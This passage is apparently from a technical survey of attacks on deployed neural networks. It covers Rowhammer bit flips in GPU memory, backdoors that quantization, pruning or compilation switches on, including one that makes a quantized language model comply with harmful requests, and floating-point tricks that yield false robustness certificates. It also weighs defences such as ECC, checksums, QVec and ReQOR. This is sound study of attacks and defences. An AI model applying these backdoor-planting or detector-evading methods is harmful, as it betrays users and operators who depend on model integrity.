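These three bit-flip studies assume that the attacker can flip any bit the search selects. In practice, attackers usually rely on Rowhammer, the rapid reading of neighbouring rows, which flips only weak cells. The positions of these cells are fixed by manufacturing, and each tends to flip in only one direction. The attacker therefore has to find suitable cells and then get the victim's weights stored in them.

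Lin and colleagues, whose GPUHammer attack was the first on a separate graphics card, found eight such bits in the four memory banks they tested on an Nvidia A6000. A flip's effect depended almost entirely on its position within the weight. Two of the four flips they tried on models hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point number, where changing a 0 to a 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.3 becomes about 19,700. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to below 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fractional part of the number and left accuracy within 0.1 points of the original.

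Random placement was enough for this purpose. With one of the damaging cells, eight attempts at moving the model around in memory destroyed almost all accuracy on average. A stealthy backdoor is much harder because it requires flipping several particular bits while preserving clean accuracy. Storing weights as 8-bit integers also rules out the easier attack, since a single flip can then change a weight by at most 128 steps.

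Precise attacks have nevertheless worked on real hardware. BridgeHammer, described earlier, planted a working backdoor through memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics. On separate graphics cards, the number of bits an attack can flip has grown quickly. The Toronto group behind GPUHammer published GPUThor in August 2026. With error correction off, it produced 377,000 flips per gigabyte on an Nvidia A5000, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. That is about one bit in 23,000, and 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards produced.

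Other attacks in 2026 reduced the need to find weak memory cells among those storing the weights, because they corrupted page tables instead of the model. Page tables record where each program's data sits in memory and what the program may access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two attacks that gained control of the whole computer this way, provided that the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was off, as it is by default on many machines. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) presented a third attack, which succeeded with the IOMMU on. An attacker with that much access could overwrite any weight directly, without having to limit the number of bit flips.

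All of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, most obviously through a shared graphics card in the cloud. A company that runs only its own trusted programs on its own hardware is much less exposed, and so is a user of a cloud service that gives each customer a separate card. Lin and colleagues note that Nvidia's scheme for dividing a card's memory among customers also prevents their attack, because it keeps different customers' data out of the same memory bank.

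### What error correction and integrity checks stop

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with each word of data. In the usual design, any two valid words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored word is still closest to the correct one, so the hardware can repair it. If two bits flip, the stored word can be halfway between valid words, so the hardware can detect the error but not repair it. If three bits flip, the stored word can be one bit away from a wrong valid word, and the hardware then mistakenly changes it to that word.

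GPUHammer produced only isolated bit flips, so ECC would have stopped it. Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%.

GPUThor flips bits densely enough to defeat this protection. With ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors, which the hardware detected, and two triple errors, which it silently turned into wrong values. An attacker trying to plant a backdoor directly in the weights would be unlikely to succeed, because they would need several silent errors that each produced the intended value, and nearly every failed attempt would raise an alarm. CyberInsider reports that an ECC-protected A6000 reset itself about once every two hours under attack. ECC therefore still exposes most direct tampering with weights.

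ECC doesn't reliably prevent a takeover of the machine. According to CyberInsider, the card reacts so slowly to a detected double error that the attacker's program can use the corrupted data first. The Next Web reports that this gave full control of the host computer on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC on. The summary in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions a demonstrated takeover only on the RTX A6000.

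The researchers found no flips in HBM, the type of memory in data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, or in the newer GDDR7. The Next Web also cites a report that the takeover method might still work on the A100, so finding no flips with the patterns tested does not prove safety. A complete fix needs new hardware that can correct several errors per word or refresh vulnerable rows before their bits flip. Until then, OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, advises its members to check that ECC and the IOMMU are active, starting with shared machines, and warns that updating the driver is not enough.

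Software can check the weights themselves. The operator stores a short digest of the correct weights, and the device recomputes it at intervals. Flipping even one bit changes a cryptographic digest, so the check catches a ten-bit backdoor as easily as damage that ruins the model. The check also doesn't depend on clean accuracy, which the attacks of Bai and colleagues and Ghavami and colleagues preserve. Lin and colleagues list checksums as a possible defence but didn't test any.

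The check has to run often enough to catch a flip before the attacker uses it. It also has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who has taken over the computer can replace the digest or disable the comparison.

In Bai and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network, smoothing each image before classification worked better than hardening the model. A published defence against bit flips lowered the attack's success from 94.1% to 86.6%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about six points, and allowing the attacker 43 flips instead of 12 brought success back to 93.2%. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut success to 64.3% and left clean accuracy at 89.9%, because it disturbed the trigger rather than the flips. Bai and colleagues didn't report whether a trigger designed to survive smoothing would restore the attack.

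Memory protection and checksums do not help against the attacker Pang and colleagues describe, who alters the model before delivering it, because the checksum is then computed from the poisoned weights. Detecting the change requires either a trusted copy of the original model for comparison or tests that happen to include the attacker's target images or trigger.

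## Backdoors that deployment switches on

DIVA searches for disagreements that compression accidentally creates between two versions of a model. A malicious supplier can instead create a disagreement deliberately, by publishing a model that behaves well until its user quantizes, prunes or compiles it. Checksums and tests of the published model don't expose the backdoor.

### Many models, one quantized version

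Rounding weights to the nearest 0.1 turns every value between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3, so models that differ only within such ranges have the same quantized version. They can still behave differently at full precision. Suppose a unit adds two weights and switches on if the sum exceeds 0.65. Two weights of 0.34 sum to 0.68 and switch the unit on, but after rounding they sum to 0.60 and leave it off.

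Dardini and colleagues define the set of all full-precision models that share a quantized version:

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(\theta) = \{\theta' : Q(\theta') = Q(\theta)\} = \prod_i [L_i, U_i]$$

$Q$ is the quantizer, and weight $i$ can take any value from $L_i$ to $U_i$ without changing its rounded value. Models whose weights stay within these intervals provably can behave differently before quantization. If an output depends on some weight, moving that weight within its interval changes the output, and if the margin is small enough, it also changes the label.

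In a large layer, these small freedoms add up. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and a step size of 0.01, ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.09. A supplier who chooses where each weight sits in its interval can give all the errors the same sign and shift the sum by 5.

The supplier first trains the model to misbehave and works out the interval for each weight. The supplier then retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its interval. The published model passes tests at full precision. When a user applies the expected quantizer, rounding undoes the retraining and brings back the misbehavior.

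Another method uses outliers. Many 4-bit formats set the step size for each block of weights from the block's largest weight. If that weight is 0.7 and the levels run from −7 to 7, the step is 0.1. Raising one weight to 7 increases the step to 1, so every weight in the block between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero. Li and colleagues note that attacks of this kind work across several widely used quantization methods.

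Researchers first demonstrated quantization-activated backdoors on image classifiers. According to Dardini and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues built the first such backdoors in language models in 2024. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends them to agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

### Translation models that confuse friend and foe

In a study published in August 2026, Dardini and colleagues applied the train-then-repair method to two English-to-Ukrainian translation models. The hidden behaviour swaps words such as "enemy" and "ally" in military messages. Dardini and colleagues measured general translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations.

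| Model | Version | Terms swapped | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion weights | full precision (16-bit) | 0% | 22.87 |
| | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion weights | full precision (16-bit) | 0% | 33.42 |
| | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

BLEU fell by 2 to 6 points after quantization. A careful user might notice the drop, but could easily attribute it to ordinary compression loss.

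They also prepared two small general-purpose language models to shift to the political right when quantized. A separate classifier scored the models' summaries of political texts on a scale from 0 to 1, and quantization moved the average score by 0.22 to 0.33. This shift is relative to each model's full-precision version, which the repair stage had trained on left-leaning texts, so it doesn't show how far the quantized models were from neutral.

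A supplier usually can't know which quantizer a user will choose, so the study also tested attacks prepared for one 8-bit method under three 4-bit formats. The prepared NLLB model swapped 83.99% of terms in 8 bits. In 4 bits, it swapped 46.33% in NF4, whose levels are spaced to suit typical weights, but only 5.12% in the other two formats, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether the behaviour survives. M2M100 swapped 86.44% in 8 bits and no more than about 6% in any 4-bit format.

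Almost none of the attack carried over in either political model, once the scores are corrected for the neutral point. The scores are likelihood ratios, where 1 is neutral and higher values mean a lean to the right. The Llama model scored 1.288 in 8 bits and 0.877 in NF4, so its rightward lean had disappeared. Dividing the raw scores overstates how much of the attack survived, giving 68% for Llama, because it ignores the neutral point.

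Switching to an unexpected quantizer is still an unreliable defence. When Dardini and colleagues left certain layers of NLLB out of the repair stage, the share of terms swapped in NF4 rose from 46.33% to 71.75%. All their results come from single runs on models of about a billion weights, and the translation data were synthetic. The 8-bit NLLB model swapped 55.96% of terms in one experiment and 83.99% in another, so the exact rates are weak evidence.

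### The smallest weight change that matters

Compression can switch on a backdoor only if it changes the weights enough to alter an output. Evans and Tanner, in work published in January 2026, derive the smallest sufficient change to a single layer. For one input, let $z$ be the values entering the layer and $\Delta h$ the change needed in what the layer passes on. The smallest weight change is then

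$$\Delta W^* = \frac{\Delta h \, z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W^*\| = \frac{\|\Delta h\|}{\|z\|}$$

The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that one can trace a desired output back to a value of $\Delta h$. This is simple in the last layer, where the smallest change that removes a margin $m$ has size $m / (\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|)$. The change must therefore be larger when the decision is more confident and smaller when the input produces stronger activations.

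Suppose the margin is 3, the length of $z$ is 10, and each class has 512 weights in the last layer. The smallest change that flips the label has size 0.21, spread over the 1,024 weights of the two leading classes. With a step of 0.01, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.005, so the combined change has size at most 0.16 and rounding this layer can't flip the label. With a step of 0.02, the combined change can reach 0.32, so rounding might flip the label.

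Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer toy network by training one layer at a time to change a label while moving the weights as little as possible. No successful weight change was smaller than the predicted minimum, and the closest exceeded it by about 6%. For changes spread over many layers, they used the looser sensitivity bound described earlier. For one input to the pruned ResNet-18, the bound ruled out a label change at up to 10% pruning, and the label changed at 17%.

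They also trained networks to respond to a trigger only after compression. The trigger was a white square for images and an inserted word for questions. The loss trained the full-precision network to give correct labels with or without the trigger, and the compressed network to give the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. These are combined attacks because they need both a model change and an altered input.

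| Compression | Network | Trigger success, before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 14.8% / 91.8% | 83.5% / 82.2% |
| 8-bit quantization | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% / 12.8% | 86.5% / 86.4% |
| 4-bit quantization | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% / 90.3% | 86.5% / 83.9% |
| 20% of weights pruned | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.1% / 96.1% | 93.7% / 93.4% |
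| Low-rank, last layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% / 98.4% | 93.7% / 93.3% |
| 20% of weights pruned | Phi-2, question answering | 32% / over 99% | 90.0% / 64.5% |
| Low-rank, many layers | Phi-2, question answering | 45.5% / 86.0% | 84.0% / 77.5% |

On CIFAR-10, about 10% is the rate without any attack. VGG-16 needed 4-bit rounding, which fits the idea of a threshold.

The low-rank rows were new, since earlier work used only quantization and pruning. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of terms of decreasing strength, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, and low-rank compression keeps only the strongest $k$. The label changes if the discarded terms contributed more than the whole margin. In the ResNet-18, dropping the two weakest of the ten terms in the last layer was enough to change the label.

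The attacks on Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, were much less stealthy. The trigger already worked on a third or more of questions before compression, and pruning lowered clean accuracy by 25 points. Evans and Tanner report that in RoBERTa, a smaller language model, pruning 5% of the weights raised trigger success from 1% to nearly 100%. However, the paper gives identical figures, including the standard deviations, for RoBERTa under low-rank compression, so one set is probably a copying error.

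### Three grades of equivalence under compilation

Users might expect compilation to be safer, because without quantization it isn't meant to change the model's function at all. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define three grades of equivalence between a model $\mathcal{M}$, which gives a score for each class, and its compiled version $\mathcal{C}$:

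- Semantic equivalence means identical scores on every possible input: $\mathcal{M}(x) = \mathcal{C}(x)$ for all $x$.
- Decision equivalence means identical labels on every possible input: $\arg\max \mathcal{M}(x) = \arg\max \mathcal{C}(x)$ for all $x$.
- Observable decision equivalence means identical labels on every input in a finite test set.

Ordinary testing can establish only observable decision equivalence. Rane's finding that 34 strict 32-bit conversions kept every decision is evidence of this kind.

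Semantic equivalence usually fails because computer arithmetic depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The first loses the 1 to rounding because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Compilers reorder and merge operations to save time. In one example from the paper, a compiler turned $((0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1)/\sqrt{1.0}$ into $0.1x + 0.2$. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their computed values can differ in the last digits.

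Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers with their compiled versions on 100 test images each, using three compilers on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. In every comparison, at least some scores differed, always by less than one millionth, but the labels stayed the same.

### How a prepared model amplifies tiny deviations

Tiny numerical differences between a model and its compiled version can matter if a supplier has prepared the model to respond to them. Chen and colleagues' attack splits the network at its first activation layer, where a unit outputs zero unless its value exceeds a cutoff. The supplier designs a trigger patch that drives one unit's value unusually high. On images with the patch, the original and compiled models compute very slightly different values for that unit, and the supplier sets the cutoff between them. The patch therefore switches the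 unit on only in the compiled model, while clean images leave it off in both.

The supplier trains the later layers to give the attacker's label when the unit is on and the correct label otherwise. Those layers have to amplify a tiny signal enough to determine the label.

Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers with the same three compilers and two platforms, which makes 36 combinations. The table shows the range of trigger success rates for the two classifiers on each dataset.

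| Dataset | Chance level | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The paper's abstract rounds this up to 100%. Each prepared model's predictions matched those of its compiled version on at least 99.9% of clean images, so comparing the two on ordinary test data would show almost no difference. Accuracy was up to three points lower than for a normally trained network, but a user who downloads the model has no such network to compare it with. Four backdoor detectors, run before compilation, gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean ones.

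A supplier can also target one combination of compiler and hardware. A model prepared for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time in that setting and at chance level in the other five. A company could therefore miss the backdoor if it tests its compiled model on a different kind of machine from the one it deploys on.

### Label changes in popular models

Chen and colleagues then looked for compilation effects in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nobody had prepared these models for the attack. Starting from ordinary photographs, they used gradients to find inputs on which a model's top two scores were almost equal, and checked whether compilation changed the label. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values as long as at least 80% of the resulting images still changed label. They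 call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

A natural trigger is much less serious than a prepared backdoor, even though it affects unmodified models. A model with a prepared backdoor gives the attacker's chosen label to almost any image that carries a small patch. A natural trigger only brings the original model close to a tie between two labels, and a difference in the last digits then makes the compiled model pick the other one.

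Natural triggers are also large. In one example, the search randomized 25,373 pixels, which left about half the image fixed if the model took images of 224 by 224 pixels, as is common. An attacker who controls that much of an image has easier ways to cause an error. The finding still shows that these 31 models lack decision equivalence, which matters when someone relies on two versions matching exactly, as in a robustness proof.

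### Backdoor detectors on quantized models

One way to catch a backdoor that appears only after deployment is to scan the deployed version. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether existing detectors can do this. They planted ordinary backdoors, active at every precision, in ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs. The trigger was a white square three pixels wide. They ran five defences on each model at full precision, 8-bit precision and simulated 4-bit precision.

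At full precision, only Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small triggers, found the backdoors, and it found both. In 8 bits it found neither, although the trigger still worked on more than 99% of images. In 4 bits it found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but not the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%. Pandey and Ye describe the 8-bit result as a fall in detection from 20% to zero, or from two detections in ten trials to none. The other four defences had already failed at full precision, so their results can't show how quantization affects them.

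The failure of Neural Cleanse looks like gradient masking. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the smallest trigger it found for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 across classes. On the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to plateaus in the quantized model's loss. The identical sizes for all ten classes suggest that the search was getting no useful gradient at all, which can happen because PyTorch's 8-bit layers generally don't support backpropagation. A search using approximate gradients, like the attacks on quantized networks described earlier, might recover the signal, but Pandey and Ye didn't test one.

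They recommend running detectors before quantization, which is sensible for an ordinary backdoor. But Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, point out that a quantization-activated backdoor is dormant at that stage, so these detectors have nothing to find. An owner who doesn't know which kind to expect has to scan the model both before and after quantization, with a detector that works on each version.

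Quantization isn't a dependable way to remove an ordinary backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors by editing the weights of models that process images and text. After 4-bit or 8-bit quantization, the edited content-moderation models either kept the backdoor or stopped working properly on clean inputs. The unedited models still worked at both precisions.

### Tampered quantization code

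An attacker who controls the quantization software can add a backdoor without preparing the model first. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QuRA, an attack in which malicious code chooses whether to round each weight up or down. With a step size of 0.1, a normal tool usually rounds a weight of 0.34 to 0.3, but the tampered tool can round it to 0.4 if that strengthens the model's response to a trigger. It does this for the weights that matter most to the trigger and least to accuracy on clean inputs, and rounds the others to preserve that accuracy.

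The code needs only the model and the small sample of data that users normally supply to set the quantization ranges. On VGG-16, the trigger succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.8%. In a preliminary experiment, manipulated rounding had a smaller effect at 8 bits than at 4, because finer steps leave less room to move each weight.

The two kinds of attack call for opposite precautions. A user can often defeat a prepared model by quantizing it in an unexpected way, but this doesn't help if the quantization tool itself is malicious. In that case the original model is harmless, and quantizing it again with a trusted tool removes the backdoor. Comparing the quantized weights with the originals is less conclusive. Rounding to the nearest value moves an unclamped weight by at most half a step, so larger changes look suspicious, but some legitimate methods also make them to preserve accuracy.

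### Defences and their limits

The best precaution against backdoors without a trigger is to test the exact version of the model that will run. Dardini and colleagues report that this would have exposed the hidden behaviour in all their experiments. It works only if the tests cover the relevant behaviour, since a general translation score is a poor measure of whether the model swaps "enemy" and "ally". If the backdoor also needs a trigger, the deployed model behaves normally on ordinary test inputs.

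Other defences disturb the rounding on which a prepared model depends. Yang and colleagues' method, QVec, quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights the opposite way before quantizing again:

$$\delta = Q(\theta) - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\delta$$

In the earlier example, rounding moved each weight of 0.34 by −0.04. With $\alpha = 1$, QVec changes each weight to 0.38, which rounds to 0.4. The two rounded weights sum to 0.8 and pass the threshold of 0.65 again. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.32 and still rounds to 0.3. The method therefore mostly affects weights near the edges of their intervals, where the supplier's repair has moved them furthest from their rounded values.

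Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared several defences on language models. Their own method, ReQOR, runs harmless text through the quantized model and gives each layer the same input at both precisions. It finds the directions in which the layer's outputs differ most and restores the full-precision result along them:

$$f^*(z) = f_Q(z) + \big(f_F(z) - f_Q(z)\big)P$$

Here $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized layers, and $P$ keeps only the chosen directions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, under the strongest of three attacks. The attack makes the quantized model comply with harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

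| Defence | Harmful requests fulfilled | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | |
| Random noise in the weights, 0.001 | 0.2% | −0.5 |
| Random noise in the weights, 0.0001 | 33.1% | +1.1 |
| QVec | 0.0% | −5.6 |
| FlipGuard (alters weights with large rounding errors) | 22.7% | −2.9 |
| QuantGuard (optimizes the rounding) | 0.2% | +0.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 2.4% | +1.7 |
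| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.0% | +3.0 |

Plain noise did nearly as well as the more elaborate methods, but only at the right strength. Seo and colleagues object that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success, and so can't use that measurement to tune the noise, QVec or FlipGuard. In this comparison, QVec lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points on the four models tested, although Yang and colleagues had reported that it preserves performance. Seo and colleagues found that the existing defences largely failed against the outlier attack, but ReQOR still worked.

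ReQOR gets its best results by restoring every observed direction, which requires storing extra numbers. With enough sample text, this approaches the full-precision computation that quantization was meant to avoid. The version with 32 directions adds only about 3.2% to memory use. ReQOR also relies on the full-precision model being trustworthy, so it can't remove a backdoor that is already active there.

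None of these methods addresses compilation, which may hardly change the weights. Chen, Peng and colleagues tried fine-tuning the prepared models before compiling them. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 24.4% and 18.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks, where chance is 10%, and to 4.8% on a CIFAR-100 network, where chance is 1%. They consider fine-tuning insufficient, although it removed most of the effect. It also needs labelled data and computing power, and it did not eliminate natural triggers. Compiler verification tools are little help so far because they check for logical errors, and the attack works with a compiler that has none.

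## Robustness proofs and the arithmetic of deployed models

No set of tests can cover every perturbation that an attacker might find. A robustness verifier tries to replace the tests with a proof. Given a model $\theta$, an image $x$ and a distance $\epsilon$, it tries to prove that no image within that distance gets a different label:

$$F_\theta(x') = F_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

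A robustness proof, called a certificate, rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, and gradient masking can't produce a false one. But most verifiers prove robustness for the function the network would compute with exact real numbers. Real devices round numbers, so they compute a slightly different function.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$. It is complete if it also certifies every image that has none. Complete verifiers typically treat each ReLU as a choice between "on" and "off" and search the combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

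Faster verifiers are usually incomplete. Many of them pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers, and these ranges can be too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a later unit computes $x - x$, the true answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. A verifier that uses such ranges remains sound but fails to certify some robust images.

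Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in a 2025 conference paper that, for interval analysis and its variants, theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed program outputs on its own hardware.

### Adding in a different order

The argument relies on the fact that the order of addition can change the result, which can also make a compiled model differ from its original. In double precision (64-bit), representable numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart, so under the usual rounding rule, computing $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

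Careful interval methods allow for rounding by moving the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact result. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example in which the range still misses the result a device computes. The exact sum of 1, 1 and $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets an interval containing only that number. A device that starts with $2^{53}$ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs $2^{53}$, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had also started with $2^{53}$, its interval would have run from $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$ and contained both answers.

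An interval bounds the device's output only if the verifier and the device do the arithmetic in the same way. Trying every order of addition isn't feasible, because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same.

A malicious supplier can build a network around a sum whose result depends on rounding. For example, a hidden unit can compute $d = 2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, and the last layer can add $1000(1-d)$ to the score of a wrong class. In exact arithmetic, $d$ is 1 and the added term is 0. On a device that adds from left to right, $d$ is 0 and the wrong class wins on every image. A similar sum, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, gives 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits, so it reveals which precision the device uses.

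Szász and colleagues planted backdoors that use detectors like these to activate only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, for instance on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary one. The backdoors misled every verifier the researchers tested. Compiler-activated backdoors also exploit differences in arithmetic, but need a trigger in the image as well.

### False certificates for honestly trained networks

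Rounding can also defeat certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that does not model rounding accurately. They used small, adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and looked for images at the very edge of what the verifier would certify:

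1. Darken a certified image until the verifier only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another $10^{-7}$ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the worst image within $\epsilon$ of the darkened one. Its margin is almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel at each step, and keep the changes that lower the margin, until rounding tips the label.

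Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with each of five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The most vulnerable method was the Winograd algorithm, which saves time by rearranging the arithmetic but makes larger rounding errors. It gave false results in 32 of 64 cases.

An incomplete verifier's loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard defeated it by building a network with weights they chose. One unit sits exactly at the threshold where it would switch on, and the competing class has a fixed score of only $10^{-7}$. In exact arithmetic the unit never switches on, so CROWN certifies the network. In practice, a rounding error can switch it on and change the label.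 Multiplying the scores by $10^7$ at the end makes them look normal, and using several layers that each multiply by 10 would hide that suspicious constant.

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a network at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 to allow for rounding error. They argue that nothing guarantees such a small margin is enough, especially if an attacker chose the weights.

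### How large the gap can be

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the gap for honest and malicious networks with the same certifier. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the margin $m$ can change per unit of distance that the image moves. It certifies an image if, for every competing class,

$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon$$

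For example, if the margin is 1 and $L$ is 2, no change of length 0.3 can lower the margin below 0.4. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

For three honestly trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the distances users would normally ask about, 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search around every certified test image found no counterexample.

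Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant of one to four million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants don't change. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the constant rounds away the fine detail of the original values. The rounding error in the scores grew about a millionfold. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within the certified distance that the network labelled differently. There were 204 such cases for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of its certified images. These are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

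The gap in an honestly built network is far smaller than any perturbation of practical interest, but a malicious supplier can make it almost as large as they like. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the two networks.

### Counting the rounding errors

Murray's remedy is to subtract a bound on the rounding error before issuing the certificate:

$$\hat m(x) - L\,\epsilon - \big(E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}\big) > 0$$

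Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the device computes, $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds its rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the error at every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The proof needs both bounds because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. On the device, rounding can make the outputs for two images differ by a fixed amount, however close the images are. The proof therefore uses $E_{\text{centre}}$ to bound the exact margin at $x$, then the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin at the other image, and finally $E_{\text{ball}}$ to bound the device's margin there.

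Murray bounds the errors layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own, so the bound after layer $\ell$ is $D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$, where $\alpha_\ell$ is roughly the most the layer can stretch a vector and $\beta_\ell$ bounds the error the layer adds. The method also checks that no number overflows. The table shows the share of test images certified for the honest networks. For the last column, the method tightens the bounds using a 64-bit run of each network.

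| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding counted | Rounding counted, with 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the malicious networks at the usual distances. It caused a large loss only on CIFAR-10. The error bound grows with the length of the image vector, which is about 207 times $\epsilon$ for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for handwritten characters. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since a network for the characters with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 points.

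The bound on each weighted sum holds for any order of addition, so the method should also withstand Szász and colleagues' order detectors, but Murray didn't test this. In February 2026, Szász reported a verifier, then unpublished, that handles different orders and bounds the team's own backdoors.

At 16-bit precision, Murray's method certified no images. It covers only networks of fully connected layers with ReLUs, and does not model the fused operations and special-purpose chips that many deployed networks use. Murray had the theory checked by computer, but not the Python program that applies it.

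### Proofs for the quantized network

Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem because integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as nothing overflows. A network that runs entirely in integers therefore computes one well-defined function. Jia and Rinard suggest quantizing the network for this reason. If activations are multiples of $s_0$ and weights are multiples of $s_1$, every product is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. When the implementation's error stays below half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer.

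The verifier then has to analyse the quantized network rather than its reference model. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe each layer as a whole-number sum followed by a shift that discards the lowest $k$ bits and a clamp:

$$y_i = \max\Big\{0,\; \min\Big\{2^{N}-1,\; \Big\lfloor 2^{-k} \Big(\sum_j w_{ij} x_j + b_i\Big) \Big\rfloor\Big\}\Big\}$$

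They stress that a proof for the exact network does not carry over to this function or to the 32-bit one. *QVIP* (2022), which uses integer linear programming, also recommends verifying the quantized network directly.

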